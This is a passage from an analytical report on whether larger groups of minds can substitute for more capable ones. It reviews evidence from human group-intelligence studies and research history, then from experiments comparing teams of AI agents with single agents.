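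Progress may be fast even if growth does not accelerate. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people, total research effort would start to grow at roughly AI's rate, even if that rate never increased. They think this could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. The equation still applies, however, so at $\lambda = 0.5$, AI labour that grew 25-fold in a year would speed up research only fivefold. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect much smaller gains in fields such as drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

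## Evidence from human groups and the history of research

The growth models need a value for the parallelisation exponent, and most of the long-run evidence on how output grows with group size comes from people. Psychologists have tested small groups in laboratories. Economists and anthropologists have compared the number of researchers, or the size of a population, with the technology those people produced.

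These data bear on whether more minds help and on whether enough ordinary minds can replace a better one. The two questions are easy to confuse, but a team could gain something from every new member and still never match one gifted outsider.

### A general factor in group performance

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists use a statistical technique called factor analysis to summarise this pattern as a single score for each person's general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) asked whether groups also have such a score. They put 699 people into small groups and gave each group a mixture of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources. They then gave each group a more complex task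 to see whether its score predicted its performance.

| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 40 groups of three | 152 groups of two to five |
| Final task | Checkers against a computer | Designing buildings under strict rules |
| Differences in group scores that one factor explains | 43% | 44% |
| Differences that the next factor explains | 18% | 20% |
| Correlation of the group factor with the final task | 0.52 | 0.28 |
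| Correlation of members' average intelligence with the final task | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, about as consistently as individuals do on intelligence tests. Woolley and colleagues called the common factor in group performance *c*, for collective intelligence.

Across both studies, *c* correlated surprisingly weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' average score on a test of recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on *c* (−0.41). Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), apparently in large part because women did better on the eyes test. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*.

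The first study is weaker evidence than it looks against a link between *c* and members' intelligence. The correlation between *c* and the intelligence of the cleverest member was 0.27, about the same as the correlation between *c* and eyes test scores over both studies. Woolley and colleagues reported the 0.27 as not significant, but with only 40 groups a correlation has to be above about 0.31 to be significant at the usual level.

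Even if *c* is real, it only compares groups with other groups. A group with a high *c* might still do worse than its best member would have done alone, and the score can't show whether a team of fifty would beat a team of five. The study does suggest that organisation matters, since groups with similar members can perform quite differently. Organisation may matter even more for a team of identical AI copies, because only the way they work together can vary.

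### The critics and the pooled data

Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, repeated the experiment in three studies with 312 people and got nearly the opposite result. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. When they combined two of the studies in a single statistical model, the figure was effectively 100 per cent, according to a summary on an intelligence-testing forum. In that model, the eyes test helped with only one task, completing words.

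Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) note in *g versus c*, a review of the whole literature, that Bates and Gupta used several puzzles of the kind found in ordinary intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters. A group can solve a puzzle like that if one member sees the answer and the others accept it, so it isn't surprising that individual intelligence mattered. Brainstorming and negotiation depend more on how people behave towards each other.

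Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, questioned whether there was a general factor at all. They re-analysed six samples from four studies and concluded that no single factor explained much of the variation across a wide range of group tasks. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, published a reply. Rowe and colleagues' figures give the critics some support. Averaged over eight samples, the factor accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences on a typical task, so most of what made a group good at one task was either specific to that task or measurement error. (They add that respectable tests of individual intelligence can score just as low on this measure.)

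Across 19 samples containing 1,359 groups, Rowe and colleagues also found, worryingly, that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every attempt by independent researchers failed at least in part. The average correlation between *c* and members' intelligence was 0.10 in the Woolley team's samples and 0.32 in the independent ones.

*c* had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks, compared with only 0.06 for members' average intelligence. But all except one of the studies behind the first figure came from Woolley's circle, and about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the effects reliably. Three older meta-analyses had found an average correlation of 0.28 between members' intelligence and group performance, slightly higher than the figure for *c* here.

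The largest pooled study, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), covers 5,279 people in 1,356 groups from 22 studies and supports a general factor. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that measures of how members collaborated were about twice as important as members' individual skill in predicting that factor. Woolley and Malone co-wrote the pooled study, so it provides a much bigger sample but not an independent check. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (2025), Kommol, Riedl and Woolley proposed a more complicated structure, fitting a model with separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning to the same number of groups.

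Some groups are probably better than others at many kinds of work, but nobody has settled how general this advantage is or how much of it comes from having clever members. This matters for testing AI teams because, if group ability is mostly specific to the task, a team of agents that works well together on software might work badly together on biology, even if each agent is good at both.

### Groups against their best member

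Comparing a group with its own best member is a fairer test of whether a group can replace a better mind. Psychologists say a group shows *weak synergy* when it outperforms its average member and *strong synergy* when it outperforms its best member. Groups often show weak synergy but rarely show strong synergy.

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) tested whether the difficulty of a task affects how well groups do compared with individuals. Participants assigned imaginary students to rooms, trying to match the students' preferences while obeying rules about who could live near whom. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. First, 1,200 people did the task alone so that the researchers could measure their individual skill. Then 828 of them did new versions, either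 alone or in groups of three who could type messages to each other. The researchers compared the groups with sets of three similar people working separately, especially with whichever of the three had the best record.

The groups found better solutions than a typical individual but slightly worse ones than the best scorer. On easy versions of the problem they wasted time, but on the hardest they were as fast as the fastest individual, and their score per minute was higher than that of even the most efficient individual. Groups lost time because they carried on experimenting after finding their best solution and then took a while to agree to stop. This lost time was much the same at every level of difficulty, but the benefit of reaching a good solution sooner grew as the problem got harder.

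These figures count elapsed minutes, however, and a group of three uses three people's time. The groups were much less than three times as efficient by that measure, so an employer paying by the hour would have done better to hire the individual. Elapsed time may matter more for AI. A developer with spare chips and an impatient customer might use three times the computing power for a small gain in speed.

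It is harder to explain why the groups didn't find better solutions. They tried more arrangements than the best individuals did, and more varied ones, yet the best arrangement they found was no better. They also failed to submit their best arrangement about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the best individuals. Almaatouq and colleagues suggest that the best individuals may have had a clearer picture of the problem, which let them reject bad ideas without trying them. If so, their better judgement made up for the smaller number of arrangements they tried.

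*The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023) uses the same experiment to compare different kinds of group. Members' average skill predicted performance better than social perceptiveness, diversity of skill and diversity of thinking style combined. More conversation took more time than it was worth, although groups whose members took turns at the task were faster. "Skill" here means how well people had already done at assigning rooms, which is bound to predict performance on this task better than a general intelligence test, so the result does not necessarily contradict Woolley and colleagues.

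Groups do sometimes beat their best member. In *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues (2014) found this was most likely when they used an analogy to prompt groups to find their strongest member and build on that person's work. There is also some evidence that groups can help with insight. *The Task Space*, a survey of research on teams, cites a 1940 study of puzzle-solving which concluded that groups were better at tasks needing originality, but not at routine ones.

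All of these groups were small, and nearly all the tasks took minutes or hours, so the results are a poor guide to what ten thousand researchers could do in a decade. They do show where human groups lose time and quality, and AI teams could avoid some of these losses. Software can save every solution and submit the best one. Copies with the same goal might agree to stop sooner. Identical copies are equally able, so a group of them can't ignore its expert, but it also has no expert to learn from.

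### Kasparov against the World

The best-known contest between a crowd and a superior mind was a 1999 internet chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, and anyone who wanted to join the opposing team. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Each side had a day for each move, and the crowd chose its moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but the position was balanced for much of that time, and he said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a single game.

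The World did much better than one would expect from a vote among amateurs, mainly because voters could draw on recommended moves and shared analysis. Microsoft, which hosted the game, had appointed four young players to recommend moves. One of them, the 15-year-old American Irina Krush, became the team's unofficial coordinator. She and her helpers collected the analysis that members posted on a public forum and arranged it as a tree of possible continuations, so people could see which lines others had already examined. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the World played the move she recommended every time.

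So for about two-thirds of the game, the crowd played the moves that one strong member, Krush, recommended. But she drew on ideas from the forum and on analysis from a school of grandmasters in St Petersburg run by Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship title during the game. No one has a reliable count of how many good ideas came from ordinary members. Near the end, voters rejected one of Krush's recommendations, and a few moves later another reached the website too late. Analysts have argued ever since about which move lost the game.

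The game is good evidence that organisation can make a group much stronger. Krush had a far lower rating than Kasparov and would almost certainly have lost quickly alone. The game is weaker evidence that numbers can replace talent, because the team included some of the best players in the world and still lost. The voters' most important contribution may have been recognising whom to follow. That is easier in chess, where members could check Krush's analysis on their own boards, than in a field where it takes years to find out that a recommendation was bad.

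A team of AI copies could build Krush's tree of analysis automatically, without needing a forum or a vote and without emails arriving late. But a team of fifty thousand copies of Krush would have had no one like Khalifman to consult.

### More researchers for each doubling

The history of research covers much larger groups over much longer periods. The most cited figures come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of various technologies with the amount of research behind them. They estimated that sustaining Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

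In terms of the research equation, this is a favourable case, although people often quote it as evidence that progress must slow down. Chip density doubled about 21 times over those four decades, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. That gives a ratio of parallelisation exponent to difficulty exponent of about 5, well above any of the central estimates for software. If better chips had directly increased the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated greatly.

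The ratio is much lower for the US economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen by half about every 13 years, and their estimates imply a ratio of about 0.3. With a ratio that low, an economy that turned all its gains into more researchers of the same kind would still slow down. The range from 0.3 to 5 is wide enough that forecasters can reach almost any conclusion, depending on which field they assume AI research resembles.

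More minds clearly helped in all these fields, since people kept making discoveries and few would expect the same progress from a tenth of the staff. But this method can't show whether they substituted for better minds. Bloom and colleagues count researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly skilled workers, so a star who earns five times that average counts as five researchers. This is a reasonable way to add up spending, but it assumes a rate at which numbers can substitute for talent, so it can't be used to discover that rate.

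Similarly, only some causes of the decline would apply to an AI workforce. Fields may have expanded by hiring less talented people, and newcomers spend more of their careers learning enough to reach the frontier. An AI workforce would escape both problems, because copies do not get worse as their number grows and need no years of training, but it would still face the fishing-out and stepping-on-toes effects in the research equation.

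### Large teams and small teams

Research teams have also grown. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi studied about 20 million papers and 2 million patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Papers by teams also received more citations than papers by individuals, and the gap grew over time. In the 1950s, the most cited papers were more likely to come from people working alone. By 2000, a team's paper in science or engineering was about six times as likely as an individual's to receive a thousand citations.

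One explanation is that science has become too large for one person to master, so problems now need several specialists. Another is that able researchers attract collaborators and money. A paper with ten authors also has ten people to present it at conferences and cite it later. Wuchty and colleagues found that the advantage survived when they removed self-citations, but the effect of good researchers joining good teams is harder to remove.

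Citations also fail to distinguish an idea that changes a field from a useful addition to it. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate the two in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019), using more than 65 million papers, patents and pieces of software. (This is the same Evans who later argued that the next intelligence explosion will come from societies of agents.) Their measure depends on what later authors cite:

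$$D=\frac{n_i-n_j}{n_i+n_j+n_k}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its sources, $n_j$ is the number that cite both, and $n_k$ is the number that cite only its sources. If a paper makes earlier work seem obsolete, people stop citing its sources and $D$ approaches 1. If people treat the paper as a further step in existing work, $D$ is negative. For example, if $n_i$ is 60 and $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both 20, $D$ is 0.4.

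Disruption fell steadily as teams got larger. Most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same people's work in small and large teams, so a preference among original thinkers for working alone does not fully explain it. The measure has weaknesses. Large teams may cite more sources, which makes later papers that cite their work more likely to cite one of those sources too, and this lowers the score. A low score can also reflect a field's citation habits more than a paper's originality. Small teams may also choose riskier projects because nobody would fund a team of fifty to try them.

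Taken at face value, the finding means that putting more people on one project changes the kind of result, not just the amount. That limits what any single exponent can describe. This effect need not limit a large population, because a company with ten million AI copies could divide them into three million small teams and let each follow its own idea. Human institutions find this difficult partly because people want to work on fashionable topics that will help their careers. Near-identical copies might also favour the same topics, but because they share the same training.

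### Population and lost technology

The longest natural experiment concerns Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia about ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, roughly four thousand Aboriginal Tasmanians lived there, with one of the simplest toolkits anthropologists have recorded. Archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains in older layers but not in more recent ones, so the islanders seem to have stopped making bone tools and eating fish. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offered an explanation in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that does not rely on differences in individual ability.

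In his model, everyone tries to learn a skill from the best practitioner. Most people end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. The average skill of a population of $N$ people changes in each generation by

$$\Delta z=-a+b\,(0.577+\ln N)$$

where $a$ is how much the typical learner loses in copying and $b$ is how widely the results vary. A bigger population has more learners, so it is likelier that at least one will equal or surpass the teacher and become the model for the next generation. Below a certain size, the losses win and the skill declines. If $a$ is seven times $b$, that size is about 600 people. For a harder skill, with $a$ nine times $b$, it is about 4,600, slightly more than lived in Tasmania.

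Critics dispute both the history and the model. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that Tasmanian tools suited the way people lived there, and that differences between hunter-gatherer toolkits depend more on environment than on population size. Giving up fish may have been sensible if seals and other game provided more fat for less work. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more generally in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016) that such models make unrealistic assumptions about how people learn, and that the archaeological evidence for them is inconsistent. Henrich and co-authors published a reply the same year.

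Other evidence is mixed but somewhat favourable to Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones, though they compared only ten societies. In a 2013 experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues taught people to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex fishing net in a computer game, then had them play in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The larger groups were better at preserving the more difficult skill. The experiment supports Henrich's mechanism but doesn't show that it operated in Tasmania, where people had thousands of years to practise and much better reasons to learn carefully.

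In Henrich's model, a larger population helps because it is more likely to produce someone exceptional, whom everyone else can copy. The ordinary members don't combine to become cleverer than the best of them. The benefit grows as slowly as it does when choosing the best proposal from a large team, because the arithmetic is the same. Going from a thousand people to a million does not quite double the second term of the equation.

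Exact copying would make $a$ zero for AI, so even a tiny population would never lose a skill. It would also make $b$ zero, because there would be no lucky copying mistakes that lead to improvement. Progress would then depend entirely on the members' ability to come up with better ideas on purpose.

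## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents are easier to study than teams of people because researchers can make every member identical and run the same team hundreds of times. An agent here is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code. Most controlled experiments have used fewer than ten agents, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### A group against its best member

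Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, hold AI groups to the standard of strong synergy, which means beating their best member:

$$g(f_1,\dots,f_n,\mathcal{I})>\max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is agent $i$'s result on task $x$ when working alone, $g$ is the group's result, and $\mathcal{I}$ is how the members interact.

A team of identical copies only has to beat one typical copy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so ten copies will give somewhat different answers, and one may be right by luck. That counts as a team success only if the team can tell which answer is right. A fair test also gives the single agent as much time to think as all the copies combined.

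Li and colleagues applied their standard to MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. The researchers' own agents posed as ordinary members and posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 answered 7.0 per cent of them correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 15.7 per cent. On MoltBook, four questions (0.19 per cent) received at least one comment with the right answer, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer for three.

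These scores are weak evidence of how well the agents reason together, because 98.4 per cent of the posts got no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, commenters answered four correctly, compared with five for GPT-5.2 alone and seven for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such small differences could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also removed the explicit answers from the comments and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-5.2 went from three correct answers to five, but it had got five without hints in the earlier comparison.

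The researchers then tried much easier tasks. They posted 103 school maths problems and had several of their agents supply the necessary facts in separate comments. Other agents ignored 93 of the problems, but 11 of the 12 attempts at the remaining ten were correct. In another 50 posts, agents only had to continue a sequence of numbers. They ignored 35 of these, and only six of the 17 replies to the other 15 were correct.

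The agents rarely tried to combine information from several sources, though they usually succeeded when they did. Nobody had given them a reason to try, and people on a human social network might also ignore a stranger's exam questions. The experiment is good evidence that two million capable agents don't become a collective superintelligence just by sharing a website, but much weaker evidence about teams organised to do a job.

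### Teams with the same budget

A team of agents usually uses more computation than a single agent, and it may do better only for that reason. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and thinking tokens are those a model writes while working towards its answer.

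The questions required several facts in combination, as when someone asks where the director of a particular film went to school. Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models of which the strongest was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the average share of correct answers over all four models and two sets of questions, for the four kinds of team that divide up the work or discuss it. (In the fifth, agents answered independently and a judge picked one of the answers.)

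| | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Agents working in sequence | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Agents solving separate parts at once | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Agents with different roles, such as sceptic | 36.3% | 36.5% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.0% |

The teams did better with 100 tokens, but models can hardly reason at all with so few. At every larger budget, Tran and Kiela found that the single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. Its lead at 500 tokens is small. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in a debate, scoring 66 per cent compared with 60 per cent alone, but the budgets may not have been quite equal in that case. Tran and Kiela noticed that a single Gemini agent tended to stop reasoning well before its limit, while a team used more of its budget because it called the model several times.

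Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything that a single agent has read and thought so far, and $M$ the messages that a team would pass on instead. Since the messages are derived from $C$, a theorem called the data processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary of a legal file can't reveal more about the case than the file itself does.

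This argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes an agent that makes perfect use of everything in the file. Such an agent wouldn't need to think step by step. Real models overlook things in long documents, and an agent with a good two-page summary may do better than one with the whole file. Tran and Kiela accept this, and predict that teams will catch up when a single agent has too much to read or when much of what it reads is irrelevant.

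### Tasks that suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The experiments used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the teams had four or fewer agents.

In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system joined their answers without checking them. In a peer team, all the agents discussed the task with each other. In a coordinated team, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. The table shows how much each structure changed the success rate compared with a single agent.

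| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent team | Peer team | Coordinated team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +75% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% | −1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −15% | −5% | −3% |
| Making items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −42% | −50% |

Financial analysis splits naturally into separate tasks. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third examines the effect on operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the materials, which all the agents could already see. The third agent did all the useful work, and the team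 used much of its budget on messages.

Across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents. This average depends on which tasks were chosen, so it is less informative than the spread of results. Teams did very well on financial analysis, for example, and testing only that task would have produced a much more favourable average.

Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this is right, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve. The rule is plausible, since an agent that is usually right leaves less for other agents to correct, but the evidence for it is thin. At web research, a single agent succeeded only 32 per cent of the time, well below the threshold, yet the best team did barely better. On a sixth set of tasks, which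 involved working at a computer's command line, a single agent succeeded 34 per cent of the time and a coordinated team did 19 per cent worse. The statistical term representing the rule was also not significant when the researchers allowed for having only six sets of tasks.

The single agents and the teams were supposed to have equal budgets, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt. But the paper also reports that single agents had about three times as many successes per token as coordinated teams, with almost the same overall success rate. That would mean the teams used about three times as many tokens. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, and their losses are more striking than their gains.

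### The cost of talking

Teams also needed many more turns, meaning occasions on which an agent thinks and responds. A single agent took about seven turns per task, a peer team 26, a coordinated team 28, and a hybrid of the two 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the relationship between the number of agents $n$ and the total number of turns $T$:

$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

This gives about 24 turns for three agents and 157 for ten. Doubling the size of a large team multiplies the number of turns by about 3.3, so each member also takes more turns. If ten agents had to share 4,800 tokens, they would have about 30 tokens per turn, or roughly one sentence. The researchers therefore expect teams of more than three or four agents to struggle on a fixed token budget. A developer with a larger budget would not face the same limit.

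Teams of up to nine agents were tested with only two models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer agents in peer teams, and gained little from having more than five in coordinated teams.

### Amdahl's law and software teams

A team can also be worth having because it finishes sooner, even if its work is no better. Computer engineers have studied this since the 1960s, when they began to divide programs among several processors. The speed-up they can get from $N$ processors is at most

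$$S=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/N}$$

where $p$ is the share of the work that the processors can do at the same time. This is Amdahl's law. If 90 per cent of a job can be divided, five workers can finish it at most about 3.6 times as fast as one. If only half can be divided, they can finish it about 1.7 times as fast. With unlimited workers, the maximum is ten times in the first case and twice in the second.

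*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the law applies to AI agents. Teams of one to five copies of the same model wrote a mathematics library, analysed data or produced a picture in code. Each project had 20 parts. In the most divisible version, 18 parts were independent of one another, while in the least divisible version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated each trial five times.

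When the researchers assigned the parts in advance, the more divisible projects sped up more, as the law predicts. The typical speed-up on the most divisible ones was 2.19, which seems to combine teams of different sizes. The limits for teams of two to five average about 2.7. Claude's teams were close enough to the limit that the gap could be chance, but the other two models' teams fell clearly short. On the least divisible projects, teams used almost six times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

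The results were much worse when the agents had to divide up the work themselves.

| | Researchers assigned the work | Agents chose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed software tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median delay from the slowest agent in each round | 2.6 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

A speed-up of 0.88 means the team took longer than one agent would have. Agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced each other's finished work, or started on a part before the part it depended on was ready. They also spent whole rounds exchanging messages without completing anything. The one advantage of choosing their own work was that fast agents could take over from slow ones.

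Amdahl's law doesn't include this overhead. It gives the maximum speedup for a team that never has to communicate, so it explains why some jobs gain little from a team, but not why a team would be slower than one agent. The assigned teams also had an advantage that most real teams lack, because someone had already worked out which parts of the task depended on which, and nobody knows that at the start of a new research project.

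The software engineer Fred Brooks made a similar point about people in *The Mythical Man-Month*, observing that adding staff to a late software project makes it later. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the same effect in teams of one to 32 AI agents. The teams used a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2 to build eight web applications, including an online shop and a birthday reminder.

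The number of tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, and then rose. Wu and colleagues call this the empirical optimum, but the name is misleading because the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew. The researchers acknowledge that tokens per agent also doesn't measure the quality of the work or how long it took. An agent with very little to do would look efficient by this measure.

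Wu and colleagues then tried limiting which agents could talk to each other. If all 32 agents can contact one another, there are 496 possible pairs, but if 31 specialists deal mainly with one coordinator, there are only about 31 links to manage. On five web applications, a team organised this way completed 84 per cent of the required features, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an older team system, but it used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. In a separate comparison, the team completed 85.7 per cent of the features and Claude Code, which the researchers treated as a single agent, completed 82.0 per cent. Both used about the same number of tokens, but the team took a third longer. With only five applications, a difference of under four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

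### Why copies make the same mistakes

Some teams have every agent answer the same question and then take a vote, rather than dividing the work. Suppose 31 agents are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority will be right about 87 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time if they always give the same answer. In the second case, 30 of the agents add expense without improving accuracy.

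Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured where real teams fall between these extremes. (Maximilien Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that people in a group each do less physical work than they would alone.) They borrowed a formula from survey research, where people from the same household tend to give similar answers and so count as fewer than the same number of strangers. For a team of $N$ agents, the effective number is

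$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+c\,(N-1)\,N^{-\beta}}$$

The correlation between two agents' answers is $cN^{-\beta}$, which is 0 if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. Here $c$ sets how similar the agents are, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the similarity falls as the team grows. If $\beta$ is zero, the effective number never exceeds $1/c$, however many agents join. If $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

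The researchers tested teams of up to 30 agents, mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each agent answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In some teams, the agents saw each other's answers before revising, which the researchers call debate. In others, each agent saw only its own earlier answer. On difficult arithmetic problems, debate gave $c=0.57$ and a $\beta$ of almost zero, so 30 agents counted as fewer than two. Agents that only reconsidered their own answers had $c=0.34$ and $\beta=0.25$, so 30 of them counted as about six. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents counted as about 1.2.

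Copies agree with each other partly because they share the same training. On the multiple-choice questions, the correlation was about 0.97 before any discussion. Discussion can add conformity. On the arithmetic problems, the correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after the agents had seen one another's answers. In the researchers' model, the effect depends on the total number of answers an agent sees, so reading four other agents' answers once has about the same effect as reading one agent's answers in each of four rounds.

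Debate raised the share of correct answers to the arithmetic problems by about 16 percentage points, from 10 per cent. Having agents check their own work raised it by 18 points and took far less computation. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that most of the benefit usually credited to debate comes from reconsidering an answer. This fits Tran and Kiela's finding that a single agent with enough time to think does about as well as a team.

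Mixing models from three companies reduced the similarity, lowering $c$ from 0.85 to 0.54 on the multiple-choice questions and from 0.57 to 0.35 on the arithmetic problems. But $\beta$ stayed near zero, so the effective number still had a ceiling, just under two for the multiple-choice questions and just under three for the arithmetic. A company that wanted many independent opinions would need agents with much more varied training than these models had.

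A low effective number isn't always a bad sign, because thirty agents that all knew the right answer would also count as one. Five debating copies of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, counted as 1.02 agents. But the model was right 87 per cent of the time on the multiple-choice questions, so much of that agreement must have been on correct answers. The researchers also measured the correlation in whether agents were right or wrong, and found a ceiling there too, which is better evidence of shared mistakes.

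The law applies to several agents answering the same question. It doesn't limit what a team can gain by dividing up a job, because an agent writing the payment page of an online shop is useful even if its copy would have written the same page. Shared mistakes would still matter if the copies checked each other's work.

### Conversations inside a single model

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, already reasons like a group. If so, comparisons between one agent and several may be less clear-cut than they seem. James Evans and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who both worked on the paper, also argue that the next intelligence explosion will be social.

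They collected the written reasoning of two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 8,262 problems and compared it with that of similar models without the same training in reasoning. Another AI model looked for signs of conversation, such as asking a question and then answering it, or bringing conflicting views together. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. The differences were larger for QwQ-32B. Both behaviours were more common on harder problems.

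This comparison can't show that conversation makes the reasoning better, so the researchers also ran experiments on smaller models. In one experiment, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, and strengthened it while the model worked. This made the model's answers more accurate and activated a wider range of internal features associated with different personalities and kinds of expertise.

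In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained models to solve arithmetic puzzles, rewarding them only for correct answers in the right format. The models began to question themselves and change perspective, although neither was rewarded. Models first trained on examples written as conversations then improved faster than those first trained on monologues, especially early on.

The experiments make it likely that something about this style of reasoning helps, but it is less clear that the helpful part is social. Someone doing their accounts can say "wait, that can't be right" and check their work without imagining a colleague. Expressions of surprise often come just before a correction, so strengthening them may make a model check more often. The researchers found that part of the improvement came through habits such as checking and going back to an earlier step. The example conversations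 may also have contained more checking than the monologues did. A better test would keep the checks the same and change only whether they appear as a dialogue.

There is also a limit to what a model can gain by arguing with itself. All the voices come from the same network, so, like the debating copies that Bertalanič and Fortuna studied, none of them can supply a fact that the model never learned. A single model does have the advantage that every voice has access to everything the others have written. If the interpretation is right, it helps to explain why a single agent is so hard to beat on an equal budget, since it already gets some of the benefits of discussion without sending messages.

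### From small teams to thousands of agents

None of these experiments tested thousands of organised agents, and the curves that fit small teams give very different predictions for large ones. With $\beta$ at zero and $c$ at 0.57, a million agents would count as fewer than two. With the values for agents that checked their own answers, a million would count as about 93. Bertalanič and Fortuna showed that results from teams of up to five can predict results for teams of 30 with an average error of no more than 12 per cent, but predicting results for a million agents requires a far larger extrapolation.

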